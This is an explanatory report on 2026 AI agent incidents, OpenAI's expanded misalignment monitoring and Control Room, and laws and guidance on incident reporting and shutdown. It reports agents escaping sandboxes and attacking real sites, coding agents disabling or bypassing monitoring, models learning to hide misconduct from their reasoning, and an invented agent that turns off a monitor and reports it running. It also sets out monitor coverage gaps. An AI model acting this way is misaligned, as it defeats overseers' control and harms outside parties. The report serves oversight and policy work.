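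Trajectory discovered the attack by reading the agents' transcripts, and told Epoch the next morning. It identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* notes that Epoch could not independently confirm which models took part, so the identification comes from Trajectory alone. There is little reason to doubt it, because Trajectory knew which model it had chosen and had little to gain from naming the wrong one after admitting to failures in its own procedures. But if Trajectory had not read the transcripts, or had not reported the attack, Epoch would have had detailed logs and no reliable way to identify the model.

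The three organisations involved each had a different record. Epoch's server log recorded the requests and messages that reached its site. Trajectory had the transcripts, which could connect a request to the agent that sent it. Google, which supplied the model through its API, should have been able to see which account was using which model and when, unless the API calls went through another provider. Epoch and Trajectory could match their records by time and content, and Google's would have given Epoch the independent confirmation it lacked.

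Detection was quick compared with the summer's incidents. Epoch noticed the agents while they were still active, and Trajectory knew by the following morning. The two organisations agreed to continue testing on a copy of the website, but on October 23 some agents reached the real one again. From October 26, Epoch took part in further tests knowing that the agents would have internet access, and its decoy received more than 65,000 further requests. GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?* reports that Trajectory suspended all its safety tests on November 2.

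The case became widely known on November 16, when the security news site BleepingComputer wrote about the two accounts. Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni* reports that Google had been told about the tests but that it was unknown whether the company had improved its safeguards.

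## Monitoring every workload: coverage and enforcement in autumn 2026

Trajectory Labs learned what its agents had done to Epoch's website by reading their transcripts. Nobody can do that by hand for tens of thousands of agents, so after July OpenAI extended its automatic monitoring, which had mainly covered coding agents. By the end of October, the monitoring also covered training runs and evaluations, including hacking tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face breach.

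### What OpenAI put in place

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, sets out the basic rule. If a model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, monitors must cover every evaluation or run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards) that involves tools. OpenAI concluded on August 7 that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities, so it extended the rule to everything Astra does with tools.

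The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that by October 29, the monitors covered every training run and evaluation of models at least as capable as Astra, and all internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They covered "most" workloads for other models that OpenAI rates above GPT-5.5 Thinking, so some workloads on strong models apparently still ran unmonitored.

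OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered monitoring system that uses little computing power on most activity and more on whatever looks suspicious. Small classifiers called activation probes check a model's internal activity for worrying patterns, and OpenAI tunes them to flag too much rather than too little. A reviewer model then reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent reads the full history and can run code to check what happened. For sensitive workloads, the system also compares the transcript with network logs and other records before it alerts a person.

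OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes did not flag, which gives a rough measure of what the probes miss. If the reviewer found three real problems in that sample, the unflagged activity would probably contain about 3 ÷ 0.05 = 60, and the reviewer would not have seen the other 57. The sample is less useful for catching a single rare event, which has only a 5% chance of being included. Leading training runs and Codex traffic skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*.

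### How quickly people find out

OpenAI's goal in August was to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitors surfacing an activity, which may be some time after the agent acts. For leading training runs and Codex, OpenAI is moving towards checks at most 30 minutes apart. An agent's act could then wait 30 minutes for the next check and the alert could take another 30, so OpenAI could meet its goal even if staff learned of the act an hour after it happened.

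In a real incident in September, a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. In July, OpenAI had taken at least 11.5 days to recognise that agents were on the internet. The September case is the best public evidence that the new system works, although it can't show how many other incidents the monitors missed.

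OpenAI also replayed the July incident with its new monitors. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI seems to be counting from an escape on July 9, and it is unclear whether the monitors reacted when agents first reached the internet on July 8.

In August, OpenAI announced round-the-clock paging of staff for the most severe alerts. By late October, only alerts from leading training runs could page someone at any hour. OpenAI limited paging for most other work to office hours, and had switched it off for internal Codex traffic because of false alarms.

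In August, OpenAI had no finished tool for stopping workloads across the company. In November, it announced Control Room. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that each research job gets its own identifier, and that the software running a model must get permission from Control Room before it produces an answer. Once someone stops the job, Control Room denies permission, and the model stops writing within 35 seconds. OpenAI wants to eliminate this delay, which occurs because servers briefly store earlier permissions.

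The coding agent at PocketOS deleted a database in nine seconds, so thirty-five seconds is still long enough for some damage. But people usually take much longer to decide whether to stop a job than software takes to stop it. On July 19, responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs more than five hours after the alert, and a faster switch would not have shortened their investigation.

| Measure | August 2026 | October and November 2026 |
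|---|---|---|
| Monitors on training and evaluations | Required when a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools | In place for all runs of Astra-class models, and for most workloads of other models rated above GPT-5.5 Thinking |
| Alerts to staff | Goal of 30 minutes after detection | Usually within 15 minutes, where paging is on |
| Pages at any hour | Announced for the most severe alerts | Leading training runs only |
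| Stopping workloads | Company-wide tool in development | Control Room in use for research jobs |
| Pausing work when nobody answers an alert | In development | Still in development, though some critical alerts already pause a workload |
| Terminating workloads that lack adequate monitoring | Not announced | Planned |

### Coverage depends on the inventory

Monitoring coverage is a fraction:

coverage = monitored agents ÷ all running agents.

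Coverage is the number of agents the monitor reaches divided by the total number running. The developer can count the agents reached from the monitor's own records, but needs a separate inventory to count the total, because an agent the monitor never reached leaves no entry in those records. Any agent missing from the inventory makes coverage look better than it is.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 agents on record and monitors 9,920 of them. It reports coverage of 99.2%. Another 500 agents are running without a record or a monitor, so the true figure is

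9,920 ÷ (10,000 + 500) ≈ 94.5%.

Coverage has dropped by less than five percentage points, but the number of unmonitored agents has risen from 80 to 580. The developer may also work on the wrong problem. Extending monitoring to the 80 agents it knows about would raise true coverage only to 95.2%, while finding the other 500 and monitoring them at the same rate as the rest would return it to 99.2%. The developer can look for the missing 500 by comparing its register with the scheduler, the network logs and the bills.

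Control Room should make the bottom number more reliable, because a research job without permission gets no answers from the model. This works only for models that run through Control Room, and OpenAI says it continually checks for any that don't.

According to *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026), researchers from METR and Redwood Research estimated that roughly 75% to 94% of certain internal agent traffic and 99.2% of internal Codex traffic was eligible for monitoring on or before July 21. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) did not evaluate the changes OpenAI was making at the time, so its figures are a baseline for the autumn system.

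Traffic is "eligible" if the monitoring rules apply to it. The monitor may still fail to read it or to recognise a problem, and staff may not act on the alert. If 94.5% of agents are monitored, the monitor recognises 80% of serious violations and staff respond in time to 90% of alerts, the developer stops

0.945 × 0.80 × 0.90 ≈ 0.68,

or 68% of violations, assuming that unmonitored agents are no more likely to commit them. Raising coverage to 100% would bring this only to 72%.

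The share of traffic monitored can also differ from the share of agents monitored. If 90 agents make 10 requests each and 10 agents make 1,000 each, a developer that monitors only the 10 busy ones covers 92% of traffic but only 10% of agents. Many low-traffic instances can therefore go unmonitored even when traffic coverage is high, like the checkpoint that OpenAI's responders overlooked in July. The wider of the two estimates also covers only models at least as strong as GPT-5.5 and requests through one interface, the Responses API.

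In March, OpenAI had reported that less than 0.1% of its coding agents' traffic was unmonitored. A 99.2% eligibility rate leaves 0.8% ineligible, more than eight times as much. The two figures may cover different groups of agents, but the difference is a good reason to check what a coverage figure includes before relying on it.

### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish

Anthropic has reported that roughly 30,000 agents were running at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August. It does not seem to have published how many of them a monitor examined, which is also needed to calculate coverage. OpenAI has described which kinds of workload it monitors but has not given a current count of agents.

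Anthropic has published more about searching old records than about live monitoring. It now requires live monitors in some of its partners' tests, but it does not seem to have published what share of its own training runs and evaluations are monitored live.

Google DeepMind has published less about day-to-day practice. Its September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework calls for safety case reviews before large-scale internal use of models that reach certain thresholds in AI research ability. It also describes automatic monitoring of a model's reasoning as an early defence against models that work against their developers. The framework does not show which of the company's workloads are monitored today.

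### When a monitored agent starts an unmonitored one

On October 20, OpenAI disclosed that in several cases an agent had launched a new deployment with monitoring turned off. The original agent was still monitored, but the workload it started was not, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports that the same disclosure described two coding jobs in early October in which agents weakened or removed monitoring for reasons OpenAI could not yet explain.

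This gap can arise even when no one means to hide anything. Suppose a researcher asks a coding agent to set up an evaluation with 300 agents, and the coding agent leaves out the monitor. Its transcript contains the command that started the evaluation and any results that came back, but not what the 300 agents read, wrote and did. The launch takes the developer from monitoring one agent out of one to monitoring one out of 301, or 0.3%.

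If the inventory lists the new workload, measured coverage falls and somebody can investigate. Otherwise, the reported figure stays at 100%. Two such launches would create more unrecorded agents than the 500 in the earlier example. The researcher is unlikely to notice the problem, because the evaluation she asked for works.

OpenAI already required Auto-Review, in which another model reviews an agent's proposed actions, for all internal use of Codex. It has now instructed the reviewing model specifically to block attempts to disable monitoring. This may stop agents from launching many unmonitored workloads, but it depends on the reviewing model recognising the problem each time.

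### Safety cases and automatic termination

Under a further OpenAI plan, each category of workload will need a safety case for its monitoring, and software will shut down workloads that don't comply. A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A useful safety case for hacking evaluations would list the models, tools and network connections involved, report how many planted violations the monitor caught, and name the person who receives alerts overnight.

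Writing one case per category saves work, since a laboratory may start thousands of similar jobs. But each case holds only for jobs that match it. If a researcher adds a web browser to an evaluation that reviewers approved without one, the job keeps its category label, but the evidence no longer applies. Software therefore has to compare each job's settings with the approved ones when the job starts and whenever someone changes it.

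The Insider reports that by November 10, every research job in which a model acts as an agent had to have an approved safety case in Control Room. This requirement appears to carry out at least part of the October plan. OpenAI does not seem to have published any of the cases or announced that automatic termination is fully working.

A developer can more easily terminate a workload for lacking a monitor than for having agents that look suspicious. Software can check whether a monitor is attached and sending reports, and the answer is usually yes or no. Deciding whether an agent in a hacking test has attacked the wrong computer takes judgement, and a mistaken termination may destroy days of legitimate work. A developer could therefore automate terminations for missing monitors long before it trusts software to terminate workloads for suspicious behaviour.

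If Control Room breaks down or someone attacks it, the servers refuse all requests until it recovers. In early November, this rule already applied to research on the most advanced models, and OpenAI was about to extend it to the rest. The rule prevents agents from running unsupervised during an outage, but one faulty service can now stop a great deal of research. People under deadline pressure may then look for ways to run models outside Control Room, which is another reason for OpenAI to keep checking for such workarounds.

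### False alarms and slower research

Serious violations are rare, so even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 out of a million daily sessions contain a serious violation, and a monitor catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless sessions. It raises 9 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real. If an investigating agent then dismisses 99% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the correct ones, staff receive about 10 false alarms and 8 correct ones a day. Staff can manage that many, but the developer now misses about two violations a day instead of one.

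This helps explain why OpenAI's system has layers and why OpenAI is reluctant to page people at night. An agent could do something serious on a Friday evening in a workload where staff are paged only during office hours. OpenAI is developing an automatic pause that would limit the damage while staff are away, triggered when nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. At that rate, every 100 chips running monitored models require about 20 more for monitoring, which is one-sixth of the combined 120, and the estimate excludes computing that nobody monitors. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* therefore overstates the amount when it describes monitoring as giving up a fifth of a computing cluster. The increase is far below the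 doubling that OpenAI researchers thought possible in 2023, but it is still large for a company that is short of chips.

The safeguards have also delayed research. Right after the July breach, OpenAI stopped its leading models from running code or using internet-connected tools in research clusters, and then reviewed workloads one by one. That summer, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. In mid-August, many Astra workloads still had to be moved to more secure systems. After the September incident, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models for another 11 days.

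Competition could weaken these rules. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety group, thought OpenAI's effort looked genuine, but said whether it lasts would depend on market pressure and on how hard alignment is to verify, according to TNW's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

### Privacy and readable reasoning

A monitor that reads everything an agent does also reads what people tell the agent, which for employees may include unreleased plans or a complaint about a colleague. The privacy problem is larger for customers, and OpenAI uses a more limited version of the system for them. This version can pause a conversation and show the user what happened, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security staff. OpenAI does not routinely send flagged customer conversations to its own reviewers.

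OpenAI's monitoring leaves gaps in what the company knows about its running systems. Its guide for software developers, *Misalignment monitoring*, says the system covers requests through the Responses API but not those through the Chat Completions API, which has other safety checks. Agreements to store no customer data can also limit how much context a monitor has. The guide warns that an action may be complete before the monitor identifies a concern, and that stopping the agent does not undo it.

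Using a monitor's results in training may also make monitoring less effective over time. A model that receives a lower reward whenever its written reasoning reveals misconduct may learn to continue the misconduct without mentioning it in its reasoning. OpenAI has observed this in experiments, so when a training attempt sets off a monitor, the company leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the attempt in the training data.

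That protects the monitor, but a model that cheats and gets the right answer still receives its reward, so training may strengthen the cheating unless staff repair the task. OpenAI has to choose between discouraging misbehaviour directly and keeping it visible, and for the written reasoning it has chosen to keep it visible.

OpenAI accidentally broke this policy by grading the reasoning of several models during training. It saw no clear loss of readability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it expects that enough training of this kind would make reasoning harder to read. It also says that newer models, including Astra, have more control over what their reasoning reveals. Activation probes and network logs do not depend on honest reasoning, but OpenAI is still testing whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.

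### What outsiders can check

The METR and Redwood researchers had deep access, including to OpenAI's internal code and interviews with about a dozen staff. They wrote a 61-page report for the company, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose what it had removed, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers expect future reviews to be more transparent.

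According to the first version of the summary, OpenAI had fixed every problem the researchers found in its production safeguards. METR corrected this on October 29 because one fix was still under way. The researchers had not verified any of the fixes and were relying on what OpenAI told them.

No outsider appears to have published a coverage estimate for the expanded system. OpenAI has tested it on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and invented transcripts, but has not published detection rates. It reports that monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than monitors based on two other GPT-5.6 models, partly because OpenAI had written the instructions with Sol in mind. Without the rates, readers can't tell whether the Sol monitors caught, for example, 95% when the others caught 85%, or 50% when the others caught 30%.

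OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 3, 2026) describes tracking how often monitors flag a model during training and using that rate when deciding whether to continue or change a run. Fewer flags could mean that the model is behaving better, that it has become harder to read, or that someone has adjusted the monitor to raise fewer alarms. To tell these apart, an outside reviewer would need a history of the monitor's settings and a set of planted violations to test it with. Checking coverage would also require the scheduler's records.

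## Duties to keep records, stop systems and report incidents

An outside reviewer can check a developer's monitoring only if the developer keeps the right records and has to show them to someone. Laws and official guidance could require both. Useful points of comparison are whether a developer must keep an inventory of its running systems, keep logs and be able to stop the systems, and whom it must tell about an incident and how soon. By late 2026, lawmakers had said much more about reporting incidents than about keeping inventories.

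### Laws in Europe, California and New York

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has extra rules for general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. Developers of these models must keep track of serious incidents, document them and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, adds deadlines. Signatories must send a first report within two days of becoming aware that their model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm.

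The code also comes close to requiring an inventory, since it asks developers to keep an internal registry of the devices and locations that store the weights of unreleased models. Such a registry would have helped OpenAI's responders in July 2026, when they were searching for copies of withdrawn checkpoints, but it would not show which instances are running. The Act's duties apply to models that a company puts on the European market, so it is less clear how far they extend to a model that only the company's staff use. Kwon and Casper named this ambiguity as one of the main gaps in the 2025 rules.

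California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, deals with internal use more directly. Large developers must publish a framework that includes an explanation of how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of those risks. They must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

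A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring also counts, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, so a developer in OpenAI's position could argue that the law did not require a report.

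SB 53 does not require an inventory of instances or a way to shut them down. California's legislature passed a shutdown requirement in an earlier bill, SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, resembles SB 53 but shortens the usual deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours.

### The guidance of October 2026

Governments have also published voluntary guidance. On May 1, 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued a 30-page document for organisations that build or use agents. Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems* reports that it contains more than 100 recommendations and treats rigorous monitoring and human oversight as "essential prerequisites". The guidance recommends starting with low-risk tasks, which is sensible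 for a hospital or a power company but of little use to a laboratory whose job is to test the most capable models.

On October 16, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published guidance for AI laboratories, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's term for AI, so the guidance applies to existing agents. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on test sandboxes.

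The guidance defines an "SI control incident" as one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". These limits count only if the operator set them to define the agent's task or to keep people in charge. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take it. Incidents count if they happen during development, evaluation or use, even if they affect no one outside the company. The guidance therefore covers internal deployment and evaluations, where most of the 2026 cases occurred.

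This definition is much broader than California's. The agents that left notes in OpenAI's package store in May 2026 were getting around the company's intention that they work separately. A developer following the guidance could therefore have classed the notes as a control incident, two months before the Hugging Face breach. A developer that judged them too minor could still have called them a "near-miss", an event that presents a foreseeable risk of an incident. But an instance that is only missing from the inventory is not a control incident, because the agent has done nothing wrong. The checkpoint that OpenAI overlooked for six days would at most have been a near-miss.

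The guidance has ten practices in five stages.

| Stage | Practices | Advice that helps a developer keep track of its agents |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Readiness of staff and organisation | Map and restrict the ways an agent could copy weights or run a model without monitoring |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. Testing and securing the monitors | Place canaries that reveal instances outside their permitted area; keep agents away from monitors and logs |
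| Respond | 5. Collecting and analysing evidence; 6. Stopping the activity | Keep time-stamped logs that resist tampering; check whether similar agents were involved |
| Recover | 7. Verifying containment before a restart | Confirm that monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work |
| Report | 8. Affected parties; 9. Government; 10. The public | Share timelines and transcripts with the victims' responders |

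The advice in practice 1 on copying weights and on unmonitored use is the most relevant to unaccounted-for instances. It covers leaked copies that no developer can stop and agents that launch new deployments with monitoring turned off. NIST, NSA and CISA also list inventories of assets and risks among the ordinary preparations a company should already have made. They give agents their own rules but do not specify what an inventory of agents should contain. This omission is unfortunate because agents start and stop far more often than the servers and laptops that ordinary inventories cover.

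A canary is a decoy, such as a false password or an unused web address, that a properly behaving agent has no reason to touch. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes placing canaries to detect instances that have gained access outside their intended bounds. The decoy address on Epoch AI's website worked similarly. A canary can reveal an agent that is missing from every list, because anything that touches it triggers it, but it can't detect an agent that stays away from it.

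National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises the later practices, several of which would have applied to OpenAI's response in July. Before restarting work, a developer should check that its strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agents did. If OpenAI had replayed the June transcripts before restarting its hacking evaluations on July 7, it might have learned that repairing the package store was not enough. The guidance also recommends "training-safe recovery", meaning that cleaning up after an incident should not reinforce the behaviour that caused it or make that behaviour harder to detect.

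Practice 5 recommends that people verify the main facts and that models from a different family check the analysis. Choosing a different family would avoid the problem METR had when it used GPT-5.6 Sol to read some of that model's own transcripts.

Under practice 6, a developer should have shutdown policies for monitor failures and tampering as well as for misbehaving agents. Similarly, OpenAI's Control Room refuses requests when it breaks down. National Law Review adds that senior leaders should approve the risks before a run starts or resumes, and that one risk assessment can cover several runs. Using one assessment for several runs has the same advantage and risk as OpenAI's safety cases by category.

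The guidance warns developers against relying only on AI to monitor AI. Johnson reports that Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems for this monitoring because there is too much data for people to read. Companies could still follow the guidance by having people check samples and serious alerts, and by using network logs as evidence that does not depend on any model's judgement.

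The guidance is less useful to a company whose systems an agent enters without permission. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, written by an executive of the security firm Mitiga, points out that the organisations harmed in 2026 were not training or testing agents, so they are outside the document's main audience. The executive also objects that the definition of a control incident excludes actions caused by an attacker's hidden instructions. An attack through the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot would therefore not count. The agencies want to distinguish a model that departs from its instructions from one that somebody has tricked, which makes sense for studying causes, but the owner of the stolen data suffers the same loss in both cases.

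A Mitiga executive recommends that every company keep an inventory of its agents, listing each one's owner, access and underlying model, and store its own audit logs where agents cannot alter them. Mitiga would benefit if companies took this advice, but the point about logs is sound, because the log of a website the agent visited is often the only record that neither the agent nor its developer wrote.

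### How voluntary guidance can gain force

Courts and insurers may give the October practices some weight even without a new law, though the agencies say the document is not legal guidance. Lawyers writing in National Law Review predict that the practices will become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably. Someone suing a developer could then ask why it had ignored official advice to keep tamper-resistant logs.

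The same lawyers warn that the advice to preserve checkpoints, reasoning and rejected tool calls may conflict with a company's deletion schedule or privacy duties. A developer has to resolve any conflict before an incident, because afterwards the records may already have been deleted.

NIST plans to revise its general incident-response guidance and may also revise its log-management guidance. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that more than 400 people took part in the workshop behind these plans. Some of them warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react. They also wanted clearer responsibilities among companies that share a system. Unclear responsibilities were the problem between Anthropic and Irregular.

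### Bills in Congress

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act in June 2026, before the Hugging Face breach (Gladewater Mirror, *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*). The Department of Commerce would decide which models are capable enough to fall under the bill, and their developers would have to report dangerous activity within seven days of discovering it. Reportable events include theft of model weights and attempts by a model to evade human oversight or resist shutdown. Developers could send an incomplete report before finishing their investigation and add to it later.

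On July 23, Moran and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. It would cover systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, at companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’* puts the maximum fine for ignoring an emergency order at $20 million a day.

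A company cannot obey such an order without a good inventory. July 23 was also the day by which OpenAI's responders had reports that the withdrawn research models were off everywhere, although one checkpoint ran until July 29. If an order had covered those models, and if the government had treated the mistake as a failure to comply, six days at the maximum rate would have cost

6 × $20 million = $120 million.

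A fine of that size would give a company a strong reason to find every copy of a model before it reports that the model is off, though the government might well have been lenient about an honest mistake. Even a perfect inventory would not let a developer stop copies of an open-weight model that others have downloaded.

Senate bill S. 5601, introduced on September 29 by Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Kirsten Gillibrand, would use Pentagon contracts to make AI companies report incidents. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) reports that the bill applies to companies that have, or are seeking, at least $100 million in Defense Department contracts for AI. They must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years, or use a model from a company that did. Contractors would have 72 hours to notify the department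 of any incident or development that presents an acute national security risk. The department would then have seven days to inform the armed services committees of both chambers.

S. 5601 mainly covers threats to a model, such as espionage, theft of weights or sabotage by an employee. It would require contractors to report such incidents, describe their access controls and recertify the information at least every 90 days. An agent's attack on somebody else would come under the 72-hour rule only if it created an acute national security risk, which many of the 2026 cases probably did not. The bill went to the Senate Armed Services Committee after its introduction and is not yet law.

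The AI INSIGHT Act, one of four bills on AI and cybersecurity that House Republicans introduced in November, comes closest to requiring an inventory, but it applies to the government's own networks. Its sponsor, Matt Van Epps of Tennessee, says it would let federal agencies see which AI agents are on their networks, limit each one's access, watch what it does and shut it off, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* cites an inspector general's review of the Department of Agriculture, which found that 73 of 82 identified uses of AI lacked authorisation and were missing from the department's cybersecurity tracking system.

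The table compares the October guidance with the provisions that sponsors and news reports describe. A dash means that they describe no such duty.

| Text | Inventory | Logs | Ability to stop | Whom to tell, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October guidance (voluntary) | Asset inventories, as groundwork | Enough to reconstruct what agents did | Yes, rapidly | Affected parties and government; the public where appropriate |
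| AI Incident Reporting Act | – | – | – | Commerce, within 7 days of discovery |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Needed in practice to obey an order | – | Yes | – |
| S. 5601 | – | – | – | Defense Department, within 72 hours for acute national security risks |
| AI INSIGHT Act (federal agencies) | Agents on agency networks | Agencies would watch what agents do | Yes | – |

In September, Senate negotiators were also drafting a broader bill that would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The draft would override state AI laws, so it could remove the reporting deadlines in California and New York unless Congress replaced them.

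### A deadline that starts at discovery

In an invented case under California's law, an agent doing ordinary work for a laboratory's staff turns off the monitor on a group of powerful agents on March 2 and reports that the monitor is running. This is assumed to meet the law's test for a materially greater risk of catastrophe. On March 4, an engineer sees that the monitor is off, takes it for a software fault and switches it back on. Nobody reads the agent's transcript until a search of old records on June 30.

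The company has 15 days from discovery, so its report is due on July 15, which is 135 days after the act. New York's 72 hours would move the deadline to July 3, or 123 days after the act. The faster law saves 12 days out of 135, because

total delay = detection lag + reporting time,

and the detection lag alone is 120 days.

The 2026 cases, such as Anthropic's false police tip, mostly followed the same pattern. TechRadar reported that Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May. The Medicare case is a partial exception, because a 72-hour rule would have made OpenAI notify the Australian government sooner after its discovery.

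If the deadline for reporting an incident starts when a company discovers it, the company can also benefit from not looking. A developer that searches 481 million transcripts may find incidents it has to report and explain in public, while a competitor that doesn't search will have none to report. Johnson writes that many of the companies' researchers think hundreds or even thousands of similar sandbox escapes may have happened over the summer. The Mitiga executive counted roughly 30 that four laboratories had disclosed.

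Lawmakers also have to decide who must know about an incident before the company has "discovered" it. In the invented case, the engineer saw on March 4 that the monitor was off but did not understand why. If that counts as discovery, the report is due on March 19. The same question applies to what one OpenAI team saw in late May, which the leaders of the July response did not know about. A law could set the deadline by counting from when an employee has enough facts to suspect an incident, but companies would then report many suspected incidents that turn out to be software faults.

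A duty to look would set a deadline for searching every run on the scheduler's list, including those the developer believed to be offline. Suppose the law gave the developer seven days after a run ended. In the invented case, the run ended on March 3, so a competent search would find the problem by March 10. California allows 15 days for reporting, so the state would know by March 25, 23 days after the act instead of 135.

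The law would need a way to distinguish a competent search from a token one. An auditor could plant fake incidents, require the company to find a minimum share of them, and use the scheduler's records to check that the search was complete. Small developers might need help with the software.

Live monitoring can detect an incident sooner than any later search. In the AISI test in which an agent attacked a GitHub project, the institute's monitoring detected unusual data leaving the test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff contained the incident within an hour, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer*. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI systems can do. If so, most of the delay in reporting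 comes before anyone detects the incident, and a law that only shortens reporting deadlines addresses the smaller part.

### Voluntary promises and binding rules

By autumn 2026, companies had also made voluntary commitments. OpenAI promised a framework for disclosing misalignment incidents after researchers exposed the messages on DseWiki. A White House accord of September 29 is also voluntary. Such commitments can start quickly and cover events that no law defines. But a company that writes its own disclosure rule can also choose which incidents are serious enough to publish, which was the point in dispute over DseWiki.

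The best argument for voluntary rules is that nobody yet knows which technical measures work. NIST, NSA and CISA describe their measures as emerging methods in a "fast-evolving area" and expect the details to change as new technical solutions appear. A law written in 2025 might have required monitors that read a model's reasoning, but newer models have more control over what their reasoning reveals. Companies may also be more open about near-misses if reporting them cannot lead to a fine.

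Supporters of binding rules answer that the government needs to know about failures whether or not a company wants to disclose them. In an announcement carried by the Gladewater Mirror, Moran says he wants AI to flourish, "but not without accountability and not without human oversight". Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, says it would give the government reliable information about dangerous capabilities without dictating how companies innovate. *Out of Bounds* (Mehta, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face case exposed deep flaws in both AI regulation and the laboratories' security.

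These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a law can require a record or a report and let the company choose the technical method. A rule that every run must be listed in an inventory would not become outdated when monitors improve. The events of 2026 favour making such duties binding, since OpenAI argued for an inventory in 2023 but did not keep a complete one.

Two bills would create investigation boards that try to preserve openness. The ROOT CAUSE Act, another of the November bills, would set up a board inside CISA with no power to regulate, and its findings would not expose anyone to liability. According to ExecutiveGov, Senator Edward Markey's bill would create an independent board with subpoena power and a system for anonymous near-miss reports. METR had no subpoena power when it reviewed the July breach.

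### Checking where the chips are

Some proposals would track the hardware that AI runs on, mainly to stop smugglers from moving advanced chips to countries that the United States bars from buying them. The Chip Security Act, a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exported chips to have a way of verifying their location.

One method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. Signals in fibre-optic cable travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the answer arrives after t milliseconds, the chip can be at most

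200 × t ÷ 2 = 100t kilometres away.

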